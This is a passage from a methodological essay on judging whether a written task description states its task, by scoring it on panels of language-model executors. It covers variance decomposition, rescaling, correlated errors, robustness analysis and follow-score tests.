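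The originality and idea-count rows come from the same prompts and models, but prompts can be compared much more reliably on originality than on idea count. By the formula above, a single response from one model has a reliability of about 0.62 for comparing prompts on originality and 0.09 on idea count. With one response from each of three models, these figures rise to 0.83 and 0.22. The prompt also affected some models' rankings much more than others'. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when told that it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second.

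Reiter and colleagues gave models the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech but varied how they presented the task. The 12 versions showed tweets singly or in groups of six, asked for the two labels together or separately, and did or didn't ask for a confidence score. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets three times with each version. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The standard deviation was 6.9 points between models, 5.7 between versions (including their interactions with models), and 0.4 between repeated runs.

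The published figures combine the average effect of a version with its interactions, but other results in the paper suggest that for hate speech the interactions are larger than the average effect. Grouping the tweets raised the share by 1.8 points on average, but the standard deviation across models was about 6 points, and the share rose in three models and fell in four.

Hardy and Kim found that the interaction of model, prompt and transcript made up 14% of the total variation, compared with 2% for the interaction of model and prompt alone. A prompt that improved one model's rating of one lesson often didn't help it rate the next. A test with only a few inputs could therefore suggest that a prompt suits a particular model when a larger test would not.

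### Comparing rival descriptions

All of these studies vary the wording, format or strategy of a prompt for a fixed task. None compares rival descriptions that make different claims about what the task is. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task and answer format. This is right for measuring a benchmark's precision, but it means that a small prompt share, such as the 2.7% on MMLU, doesn't measure how much a wrong description would lower the score.

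Variance components depend on which texts are in the table. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many responses ran too long and were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. A table of ten accurate paraphrases would make descriptions look unimportant, but adding "Reverse the word" to it as a description of the antonym task would make them look decisive.

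The transfer tables made by Lesort and colleagues and Chlenski and colleagues are closer to what is needed, because they run rival prompts on the same executors. Both report changes from an original prompt $d_0$. Apart from noise, each change is

$$s(d,e) - s(d_0,e) = (\alpha_d - \alpha_{d_0}) + (\gamma_{de} - \gamma_{d_0e})$$

The executor effect cancels in a table of score changes, leaving an average effect for each prompt and an interaction. However, optimizing a prompt for one model may change its format or worked examples without changing the information it contains about the task.

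Chen and colleagues compared four methods of instructing a model on 23 reasoning tasks, using 17 models and three reasoning settings of another, o3-mini. Two methods use a short phrase as the task description, and two have the model write a fuller instruction from example questions. In a rough calculation from the published scores, the executor accounts for 96% of the sum of squares, the method for 1.8% and interaction plus noise for 2.1%. The reliability of a method's average is about 0.44 with one executor, 0.70 with three and 0.89 with ten. These figures happen to be close to those in the invented table, though the differences between methods are far smaller.

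Much of that interaction may be noise. Each score covers 25 questions per task, or 575 in all. If each score came from a separate sample of that size, sampling alone would produce about as much variance as the calculation attributes to interaction and noise together. Using the same questions for every method would reduce the noise, but the published averages don't show by how much. The rows are also methods, not fixed texts, and with two of the methods each model followed instructions it had written itself. Those scores therefore include any advantage a model gets from following its own instructions.

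On a separate task, decoding words in which every letter has been shifted along the alphabet, the interaction is too large to be noise. Replacing the short phrase with a prompt that asks for a strategy before the answer raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 6.9% to 13.8%, but lowered the score of o3-mini at its highest setting from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute o3-mini's losses to answers in the wrong format. In the additive model, these losses would be part of the interaction.

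A direct test would be inexpensive. An experimenter could take one of the instruction induction tasks, collect ten descriptions of it, including correct, vague and wrong ones, and run each on ten executors. With 200 shared inputs and two runs, this would take 40,000 short answers. People could rate the descriptions' accuracy before the runs. The experiment would show how large the description effects are compared with the interactions, and whether the descriptions with the highest average scores are the accurate ones.

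## Choosing a panel of executors and combining their scores

In an experiment with ten descriptions and ten executors, the choice of executors can determine which description scores highest. An executor panel is a set of different executors that each run every description. To build one, a researcher has to choose the executors, put their scores on a common scale, and combine the scores.

### Choosing the executors

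A panel is more informative when its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, which covers 349 models, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. A panel should therefore vary in developer, architecture and size, and in training data where developers disclose it.

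Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across developers and architectures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors. Taking the best model from each developer is therefore a poor way to get varied errors.

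Models of different sizes or strengths may also benefit differently from the same text, and a panel of similar models would not reveal this. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that written instructions for agents helped smaller models relatively more. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports similar gains for all models when partial success counted, but larger gains for stronger models when every requirement had to be met.

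For agents, the executor includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-written instructions called skills. With the skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the tests in one harness and 52.8% in another.

The next step is to exclude executors that fail even with a description known to be correct. Correct descriptions of arithmetic tasks raised OPT 6.7B's accuracy by only four points, so its scores could hardly distinguish a good description from a bad one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes a similar screen, which kept additional models only if at least half of their outputs were valid. The researcher should fix the threshold in advance and screen with a description that isn't under comparison, because otherwise it would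 be easy to drop executors until a favourite description wins.

Some executors should play no part in writing or selecting descriptions, so that their scores test whether the winning description works on models it wasn't fitted to. Holding out every model from a given developer is safest, since related models may behave similarly. The evidence that models do better with text from their own family is mixed, though. When Mayne and colleagues used five models to predict other models' decisions from those models' explanations, Gemma seemed to do relatively well with explanations from Gemma models, but the two OpenAI predictors showed no such bias. If a researcher revises a description in response to the held-out scores, those executors no longer count as held out.

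### Rescaling between two reference scores

Executors differ in what they can do without a description and in what they can do with a good one. The researcher can measure both and rescale each score:

$$g(d,e) = \frac{s(d,e) - s(\varnothing,e)}{s(d^*,e) - s(\varnothing,e)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no description and $d^*$ is a verified description. A value of 0 means the description adds nothing, and 1 means it works as well as $d^*$. All three prompts should include the same formatting instructions, so that a description doesn't score higher just for specifying the answer's format.

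Rescaling never changes the order of the descriptions on a single executor, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides the results by another. But it can change the order of their average scores over a panel, as in this invented example.

| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description (%) | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Verified description (%) | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Description D (%) | 74 | 64 | 69 |
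| Description E (%) | 58 | 76 | 67 |
| D, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| E, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

D produces more right answers, but E provides a larger share of the verified description's benefit, averaged over the two executors. The verified description adds 80 points on executor 1 and 20 on executor 2, so rescaling makes each point on executor 2 count four times as much. The raw mean, like percentage points, suits an engineer. The rescaled mean is better for comparing how much of the task each description conveys, but a wrong description still gets full credit if the executors repair it.

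Rescaling becomes unreliable when the two reference scores are close. Suppose a third executor scores 88% with no description and 90% with the verified one. D scores 91% on it and E scores 87%, which rescale to 1.5 and −0.5. D's rescaled mean over the three executors is now 0.83 and E's is 0.30, so a four-point difference on an executor that scores almost as well without a description has reversed the ranking.

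If each of the three scores has an independent standard error of $\sigma$, and *R* is the difference between the two reference scores, the standard error of *g* is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{R}\sqrt{1 + g^2 + (1-g)^2}$$

With $\sigma$ at 4 points and *g* at 0.5, this is 0.06 on executor 1, 0.24 on executor 2 and 2.4 on executor 3. A researcher could require a minimum *R*, for example 20 points, and report raw scores for executors below it. A researcher could also divide the panel's total gain by its total *R*, which avoids tiny denominators but always ranks descriptions in the same order as the raw mean.

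Normalized gain instead takes a perfect score as the upper reference, so it needs no verified description. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the skills raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 15.8 points in the OpenHands harness and Grok 4.3's by 18.8. But GPT-5.5 started with a much higher pass rate, so it achieved 32.6% of its possible improvement and Grok only 24.4%. However, a weak executor may fall short of 100% however good the description is, so its rescaled score still partly reflects its ability. For a biologist with a new dataset and no verified description, the executor's score with worked examples may be a more realistic upper reference.

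### Four ways to combine the scores

The table shows invented rescaled scores for three descriptions. Executors 1 to 4 took part in selection, and two others were held out.

| Description | Executors 1 to 4 | Mean | Minimum | Share improved | Held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90, −0.05 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 3 of 4 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 |
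| R | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 0.10 |

The description with the highest mean score works best if each of these executors is equally likely to run it. That description is P, even though it is useless on executor 4.

Taking the minimum score across executors selects the description that works best in the worst case. This favors descriptions that leave little to guess, because a gap in the text lowers the minimum if even one executor fills it wrongly. But the minimum depends entirely on the weakest executor. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average gain from the skills was 16.6 points and the smallest was 4.1, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the minimum would make the skills seem to help very little.

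Noise also lowers the minimum, and more so in larger panels. If a description's true score is 0.60 on all ten executors, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the expected minimum is about 0.52. Minimums are therefore comparable only between descriptions scored on the same panel. Rerunning the lowest-scoring executor on new inputs would show how much of its low score was due to noise.

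The share of executors that a description improves shows how widespread its benefit is but not how large. Q and R have the same share, although R is nearly useless. Jev's chess prompt also improved all seven other models, but one by only about one puzzle. The skills improved all 18 combinations of model and harness, but this is less surprising because Li and colleagues had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

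The held-out mean estimates how well a description will work on executors that had no influence on it. P falls from 0.70 to 0.40 on this measure and Q stays at 0.60, so Q is the safer choice for anyone who expects to change models. The estimate is imprecise with only two or three held-out executors. A sensible approach is to select a description by its mean or minimum score, then report its held-out mean alongside its score on each executor.

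### Ten executors as witnesses

Averaging over many executors reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If *n* executors have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent errors would give $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent executors,

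$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten executors with a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more executors with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of $\rho$. Kohli later measured $\rho$ for nine models acting as judges and found an average of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Some of their shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, since human annotators often disagreed about the same items. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

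*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares several panels on the same 400 items, each a judgment of which of two responses is better.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3 |
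| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0 |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5 |

The three leading models come from different developers, but together they are equivalent to less than one and a half independent judges. Adding the open-weight models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges, because the average correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the full panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges. This lower accuracy matters for judging, but someone scoring descriptions already has the right answers and wants executors that respond differently to the text.

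Correlated errors also affect significance tests. If ten executors answer the same 100 inputs, their 1,000 answers aren't independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues resampled sets of 100 items from one category, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that treated each item as one observation. The same applies to task descriptions, so an evaluator should average the executors' scores for each input before calculating the standard error across inputs.

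For an auditor, a score is in error when it misrepresents the description's accuracy. Ten executors that can all form plurals will all overrate "Add 's' to the end of each word", and an auditor can't detect this from the high reliability of their average, because an error they all share counts as part of the description effect. To estimate $\rho$ for this kind of error, a researcher could have people rate a set of descriptions for accuracy, predict each executor's scores from those ratings, and correlate the residuals between executors. The studies of judges don't provide this estimate.

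When every executor in a panel fails, the description may be at fault rather than the panel. The five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used all gave the wrong answer together 5% to 15% of the time. Given their individual accuracies, this would happen about 0.03% of the time if their errors were independent. Part of the excess presumably comes from misleading explanations, which such a test should detect.

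Mayne and colleagues also checked whether their predictors ranked the 18 explaining models in the same order. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, agreement among the five predictors was 0.75. Averaging scores over groups of two, three and four predictors raised agreement between the groups' rankings to 0.86, 0.91 and 0.95. The last figure is inflated because any two groups of four of the five predictors share at least three members.

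### Seven models scoring the same texts

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured how reliable the average of seven models' scores is, with each model from a different developer. Using identical prompts, the models scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers talk to financial analysts, on 13 measures such as sentiment and political risk. The models read the question-and-answer section of each call.

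The table gives two reliabilities for the seven-model average. The first is for the ranking of the calls and uses the same formula as the reliability of a description's average. The second is for the scores themselves, so it also counts differences in how high each model tends to score.

| Measure | Reliability of ranking | Reliability of score level |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Innovation | 0.940 | 0.884 |
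| Climate risk | 0.929 | 0.908 |
| Uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.648 |
| Specificity | 0.875 | 0.838 |
| Corporate culture | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| Teamwork | 0.862 | 0.751 |
| Political risk (five models) | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Quality | 0.835 | 0.735 |
| Respect | 0.812 | 0.645 |
| Management clarity | 0.797 | 0.706 |
| Integrity | 0.760 | 0.508 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.492 | 0.219 |

Averaging the executors' scores gave a usable ranking for every measure except the specificity ratio. Score levels were less reliable, and only five measures reached 0.80. For integrity, the average ranked the calls fairly well, but the level of that average depended heavily on which models were in the panel.

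The specificity ratio had the most explicit instructions. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the total number of words. But their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri used the true count instead, the average correlation between two models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a clear description didn't help executors that couldn't carry it out, and averaging seven of them didn't solve the problem. Newer models do better. On 250 of the calls, replacing an OpenAI and a Google model with their September 2026 successors raised the correlation between the two from 0.37 to 0.61.

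The reliabilities describe how well the models' average rating distinguishes earnings calls, not task descriptions, so the figures don't apply to an executor panel. The difference between rankings and levels still applies. A panel can rank descriptions reliably even if its mean score would change with different members, so a mean of 70% on one panel isn't comparable with 75% on another. Rescaling should reduce this problem by removing differences in the executors' starting points and ranges.

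The study also shows that screening risks removing executors that follow instructions strictly. Two models gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of exactly zero, so Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded them from that measure. The prompt had told the models to answer zero unless the text referred to political risk explicitly, and these two may have applied that rule more strictly than the others. A strict executor is valuable in a panel because it is less likely to compensate for errors in the description. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, testing it with a verified description whose correct outputs vary would show whether it is strict or unable to do the task.

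### Costs and the case for a single executor

Scoring 50 candidate descriptions and the two references on 200 inputs takes 10,400 answers with one executor and 104,000 with ten. Scoring them all with two dissimilar executors, then running only the five best candidates and the references on the other eight, would reduce the total to 32,000. Those eight would also have no influence on which candidates were selected. A smaller panel may be nearly as good. Kohli found that the effective number of judges in a panel of five was 90% of that in a panel of nine.

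A single fixed executor is cheaper still, and its scores are easier to compare. If every research group uses the same archived open-weight model, a new description's score can be compared with one from two years earlier. A panel that includes commercial models changes whenever a developer retires one of them, and its average score may then shift even though the descriptions haven't changed.

However, a fixed executor repeats the same bias in every comparison. It may consistently favour descriptions that omit what it would assume anyway, and research groups that all use it could agree with each other without detecting this. One compromise is to include the same archived model in every panel and report its score separately. Boustanifar and Mansouri recommend at least checking results on a second model, which takes few resources, and reporting any large difference as a finding.

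## Is success across executors evidence of what a description says?

An auditor who trusts a panel's average relies on an argument with four steps.

1. Executors have different quirks, including the phrasings that suit them and the assumptions they make when a text leaves something out.
2. They have a language in common.
3. A description that works on many executors therefore probably doesn't owe its success to the quirks of any one of them.
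4. So it probably works because of what it says in that language.

Success across executors is evidence of what a description says only if language is the main thing the executors share. But most of them can also form English plurals without instructions, and many learned from the same web pages. Biologists and psychologists have dealt with the same problem, where several methods agree for a reason unrelated to what is being studied.

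### Robustness and convergent validity

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, discussed mathematical models that all contain false simplifications, so a result might follow from a simplification and not from the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. He called a result robust if all the models gave a similar one, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

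One of his robust results is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. Three models support this result. The first has two separate habitats, another has a continuous range of environments, and the third follows a single gene with two variants.

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended the idea to experiments, measurements and perception. If *m* methods fail independently, each with probability $p_0$, the probability that they all fail is $p_0^m$. For example, three independent methods that are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong 0.8% of the time.

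Executors are more like psychological tests than like biologists' equations, because running a description produces new observations. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called each test a "trait-method unit", since its score reflects both the trait and the way of measuring it. Execution accuracy likewise reflects both the description and the executor. Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, and placed the two on a continuum. Agreement between two models from one developer would fall towards the reliability end.

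Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, meaning that a test must not agree too closely with tests of other things. Their classic example of failure is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the same kind of exercise in a mental alertness test. The scores therefore depended more on the kind of exercise than on anything specific to social intelligence.

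### Agreement from a shared mistake

Wimsatt's calculation holds only if the methods fail independently, and he describes a case where they didn't. Twelve mathematical models dealt with group selection, natural selection between groups of organisms rather than individuals. Almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found a strong effect. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement illusory robustness.

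Levins gives a smaller example, in which two quite different sets of equations imply that a species with a high growth rate will have a smaller average population. But in both, a high growth rate also makes the population crash faster when it gets too large, and that may not be true of real species. Adding a term for outside predators can reverse the result.

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected more generally, in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is known to be true (as explained by Weisberg, 2005, in *Robustness Analysis*). But Levins wanted to use the method when every model is false.

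Their objection also applies to executors. If a panel included an ideal reader, which responded only to a description's content, success on that one executor would be enough and the others would be redundant. Without an ideal reader, even success on every executor guarantees nothing about content, so the auditor can only look for evidence that makes one explanation more probable than another.

Weisberg replies to Orzack and Sober that agreement among models is only the start of the analysis. He also asks for a sufficiently diverse set of models. Researchers then look for the structure in the models that produces the shared result and ask whether it exists in nature. For a task description, this means finding what the executors share that makes the description work on all of them. This could be English or a tendency to answer in the passive voice.

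Strict independence is probably too much to ask. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses the condition that, if a result is true, the chance of deriving it under one simplifying assumption doesn't depend on the chance under another. The paper accepts Margherita Harris's criticism that models shown to be robust violate this condition, but still defends the value of showing robustness. A new executor is useful if it would fail were a particular rival explanation true. For example, an executor that forms plurals badly tests whether "Add 's' to the end of each word" needs repair, while a tenth model that forms them well does not.

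### Correct descriptions that fail and poor ones that succeed

A description can state its task correctly and still fail on most of the executors it is tested on. Singh and colleagues ran correct descriptions of ten language tasks on four executors. Accuracy was 9.0% on GPT-J, 10.7% on OPT, 31.0% on GPT 20B and 37.6% on GPT-3. In their arithmetic tasks, AutoPrompt's barely readable strings scored higher on OPT than the correct descriptions did (18.9% versus 12.7%).

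Such failures can come from weak execution, as with the Tower of Hanoi, or from an answer in a form the scoring script can't read. An executor may also lack knowledge that the task requires. "Name the country's capital" is a complete description, but it won't help a model that doesn't know the capitals.

A poor description can succeed across executors because they share a prior, as when they repair a faulty plural rule. It can also succeed because it contains the answers, like a chain of thought that ends with the patient's score. Worked examples are a less clear case. They can convey a good deal about the task, but the sentence that accompanies them may be empty or wrong, and the score does not show this. Several models may also respond to the same trigger, such as a request for brevity in a prompt about something else.

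Transfer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a description to state its task. It can still be evidence that the description does so, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often descriptions transfer without stating their task and how often they state it but fail to transfer.

### How much evidence a transfer provides

Let *C* mean that the description states the task, and let *T* mean that it works on every executor in the panel, by some standard fixed in advance. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

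$$\frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(T \mid \text{not } C)}$$

which is how many times more probable the transfer is if the text states the task than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of *C* before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

A simple model shows how the ratio depends on the panel. Suppose a description that states the task works on each executor with probability *r*, independently. One that doesn't state it has a probability *h* of benefiting from something all the executors share, in which case it works on every one of them. Otherwise, it works on each executor by accident with probability *q*. For *n* executors,

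$$\text{ratio} = \frac{r^n}{h + (1-h)\,q^n}$$

If *h* is zero, this is Wimsatt's case of independent methods, and the ratio grows very quickly as executors are added. With *r* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.2, it is about 5 for one executor and 107 for three. If *h* is greater than zero, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*h*, however many executors there are.

As an invented example, suppose that one in five candidate descriptions states its task and that *h* is 0.10. Shared priors account for 0.05 of *h*, leaked answers and worked examples for 0.03, and shared triggers for 0.02.

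| Test that the description passes | *h* | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it states the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 20% |
| One executor | 0.10 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Three executors | 0.10 | 8.0 | 67% |
| Ten executors | 0.10 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Three executors, no answers or examples in the text | 0.07 | 11 | 73% |
| Three executors, also with a task that priors don't favour | 0.02 | 31 | 89% |

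Going from three executors to ten slightly weakens the evidence, because three executors already eliminate nearly all the accidental successes, and requiring success on all ten rejects 40% of the correct descriptions. The real loss is probably smaller. A hard task is hard for every executor, so a correct description's failures are probably more correlated across executors than in the model. Accepting success on nine out of ten would also reduce the loss, but it wouldn't raise the limit of 1/*h*. The two controls in the last rows help much more than adding seven executors.

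Screening out weak executors matters because it raises *r*. If *r* were 0.5, success on three executors would raise the probability from 20% to only 23%, and failure would leave it at about 20%. With *r* at 0.95, a failure would lower the probability to 4%. But screening may also raise *h*, because capable executors are better at repairing faulty descriptions.

A standard format instruction helps with both terms of the ratio. Correct descriptions no longer fail because the answers are unreadable, and poor ones no longer benefit from being the only prompts that specify a format. Comparing every score with a no-description baseline excludes cases where the executor would have done the task anyway. It doesn't exclude cases where the executor repairs a poor description, since "Add 's'" may prompt it to form plurals that it wouldn't have formed unprompted.

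Selection also affects the ratio. The description an optimizer selects will probably do well on the executors used to select it, whether or not it states the task, so its success on those executors has a ratio close to 1. Success on held-out executors is much more informative.

The numbers in the table are guesses, but a researcher could estimate them by having people judge whether each of a hundred descriptions states a known task, then running all the descriptions on the panel. The results would show how often accurate and inaccurate descriptions work, and how often an inaccurate one works on every executor in the panel.

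### Three views of content

The calculation so far has assumed that whether a text states a task is a fact independent of how executors respond. Some people would say that no executor test can establish this fact. Suppose developers trained every model to respond to the word "bluebell" by translating the input into French. The word would be a perfect prompt on every executor, yet a person reading it wouldn't know what to do. Conversely, "Translate the input into French" would still state the task if every model lost the ability to translate into French. On this view, meaning depends on how English speakers use the words, and testing a larger panel only provides more facts about models.

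A rival view is that a description's content is whatever a wide class of competent readers can use. Words have meanings because people respond to them in regular ways, and a linguist studying an unfamiliar language has little other evidence of what its words mean. If people also began to use "bluebell" as a request for French, the word would mean that. On this view, the prompt in the example fails because the class of readers was too narrow. The view has some trouble with "Add 's' to the end of each word", though. If most competent readers would write "lives" for "life", the view implies that the sentence states the plural rule correctly, although its words do not.

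An engineer may doubt that the dispute matters, because a large test on realistic inputs measures directly how well a prompt works on a particular model, and judging the prompt's accuracy by reading it predicts that result less reliably. This reasoning is hard to fault as long as the model and the inputs stay the same. However, an engineer who expects model updates has some reason to care about content. Yang and colleagues found that a model is more likely to stop meeting a requirement after an update if the prompt leaves that requirement unstated.

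For an auditor or a scientist, meaning seems a better definition than success across executors, because they need a sentence that informs a person. Executor tests are still useful because the two usually go together, as a thermometer reading and the temperature do. The two definitions give different answers mainly when models and people respond differently to the same text, so it makes sense to test descriptions on people as well as models.

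### Editing the description to name another task

The best way to lower *h* may be to change what the description asks for and see whether the executors' answers change to match. This is the equivalent of testing discriminant validity. If a description of task A is edited to describe task B, executors given the same inputs should switch from the answers to A to the answers to B.

Call the two descriptions $d_A$ and $d_B$, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of outputs that match each task's answers. An executor's follow score is

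$$F(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[s_A(d_A,e)-s_A(d_B,e)\big]+\big[s_B(d_B,e)-s_B(d_A,e)\big]\Big\}$$

An executor that does task A out of habit scores well on A with both texts, so the habit cancels out.

Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment, in which models were told to answer reading questions either correctly or incorrectly, is nearly this test. If every answer names one of the options, the two brackets are equal and the follow score is the difference between the two published accuracies. It is 91 points for the largest Qwen model but 1 point for the smallest, even though the smallest model's ordinary accuracy is 70%.

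Singh and colleagues ran an even simpler version by changing one word in "Return the ____ of the inputs". Their chart normalizes accuracy within each task, so it shows which word worked best but not how often the model was right. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, three versions of a task differ only in their rules. GPT-6 Astra's 38% success on all three versions also measures how well it follows the rules, though ordinary execution failures lower the figure too.

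An edit can succeed without the executor using the whole sentence. The word "French" anywhere in a prompt might be enough to trigger translation. To rule this out, an experimenter can reorder the words so that they describe a different task, for example by changing "Sort alphabetically, not by length" to "Sort by length, not alphabetically". An executor that responds only to keywords, whatever their order, would do the same thing with both.

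The test also works on texts that are hard to interpret. In the garbled string about soil, one could replace "két" with "három" (Hungarian for "three"). If the executors then name three ways to aerate soil, that fragment is part of the content. The prompt about coloured tiles could be changed to ask for a tile that doesn't fit the slot. If Qwen then chose wrong options, it would have been treating the original story as an instruction to choose the right option.

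If an executor follows an edited description, that doesn't prove the original description is accurate. The executor might turn "life" into "lifex" when told to add an *x*, but still produce "lives" when told to add an *s*. Together, these results show that the executor can apply the rule literally and is repairing the original description.

### Paraphrases and unusual tasks

A description that works because of its content should still work when paraphrased. Paraphrasing is most likely to remove effects that depend on particular tokens, so it mainly reduces the part of *h* that comes from shared triggers. It does little to reduce the part that comes from priors. For example, GPT-3's phrase "The friend wrote the following output:" would probably work about as well for passivization if it read "My friend's answer was:".

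The person or model that writes the paraphrases shouldn't know the answer key or the scores. Someone who knows that the task is to form plurals could easily turn "Add 's'" into "Make the word plural" and correct the mistake without noticing. A lower score after paraphrasing can also come from either the description or the executor. The robot policy that lost almost half of its success with paraphrased commands did so even when the new wording described the same task, and extra training removed most of the loss. The original commands had stated the task correctly, but the executor was sensitive to wording.

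Using unusual tasks is a more direct way to keep executors from succeeding through their priors. If the right output for "cat" is "caten", no executor will produce it from a vague request for plurals. Success is then much stronger evidence of what the description says, but correct descriptions may also fail more often, since models sometimes revert to the familiar task. Scoring the verified description on the same task would show how much *r* has fallen.

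A biologist can't choose an unusual rule for a protein dataset, because the rule is a fact of nature, but may still be able to choose unusual inputs. For example, if an executor might be relying on a common association between a protein's name and its function, the test could include proteins for which that association is wrong, or replace the names with neutral labels.

### Human readers

The most direct way to check whether a text informs people is to test it on people, but studies with human readers have mostly asked for ratings. In Singh and colleagues' study, doctoral students rated how "interpretable and accurate" the machine-written descriptions were. The normalized ratings below are percentages of the maximum, and the last column is the share of the correct description's gain that GPT-3 achieved.

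| iPrompt's descriptions | Human rating (%) | Passed keyword check (%) | GPT-3 accuracy (%) | Share of the correct description's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tasks | 60 | 60 | 62.1 | 71 |
| Language tasks | 56 | 37 | 11.7 | 13 |

The students rated the two sets almost equally, but the descriptions of the language tasks helped GPT-3 far less. Those descriptions may have been worse, since GPT-3 did much better with the correct ones and fewer of the machine-written ones passed the keyword check. The students' rating combined readability with accuracy, so a fluent but mistaken description could earn a fair score. Separate ratings would have shown whether the descriptions were inaccurate or GPT-3 couldn't use good ones.

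Pal and colleagues also had people judge explanations without using them, because the medical calculations required expertise that many raters lacked. Sharing an explanation raised agreement between models on those calculations from 25% to as much as 66%, but there is no comparable figure for people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* did have people use explanations to predict a model's answers.

The same method would suit task descriptions. Volunteers would receive a description and twenty inputs, with no answer key, and write an output for each. They wouldn't need special knowledge for the instruction induction tasks. People also correct for faulty instructions, so the volunteers should mark any input where the description didn't determine the answer or where they departed from its wording.
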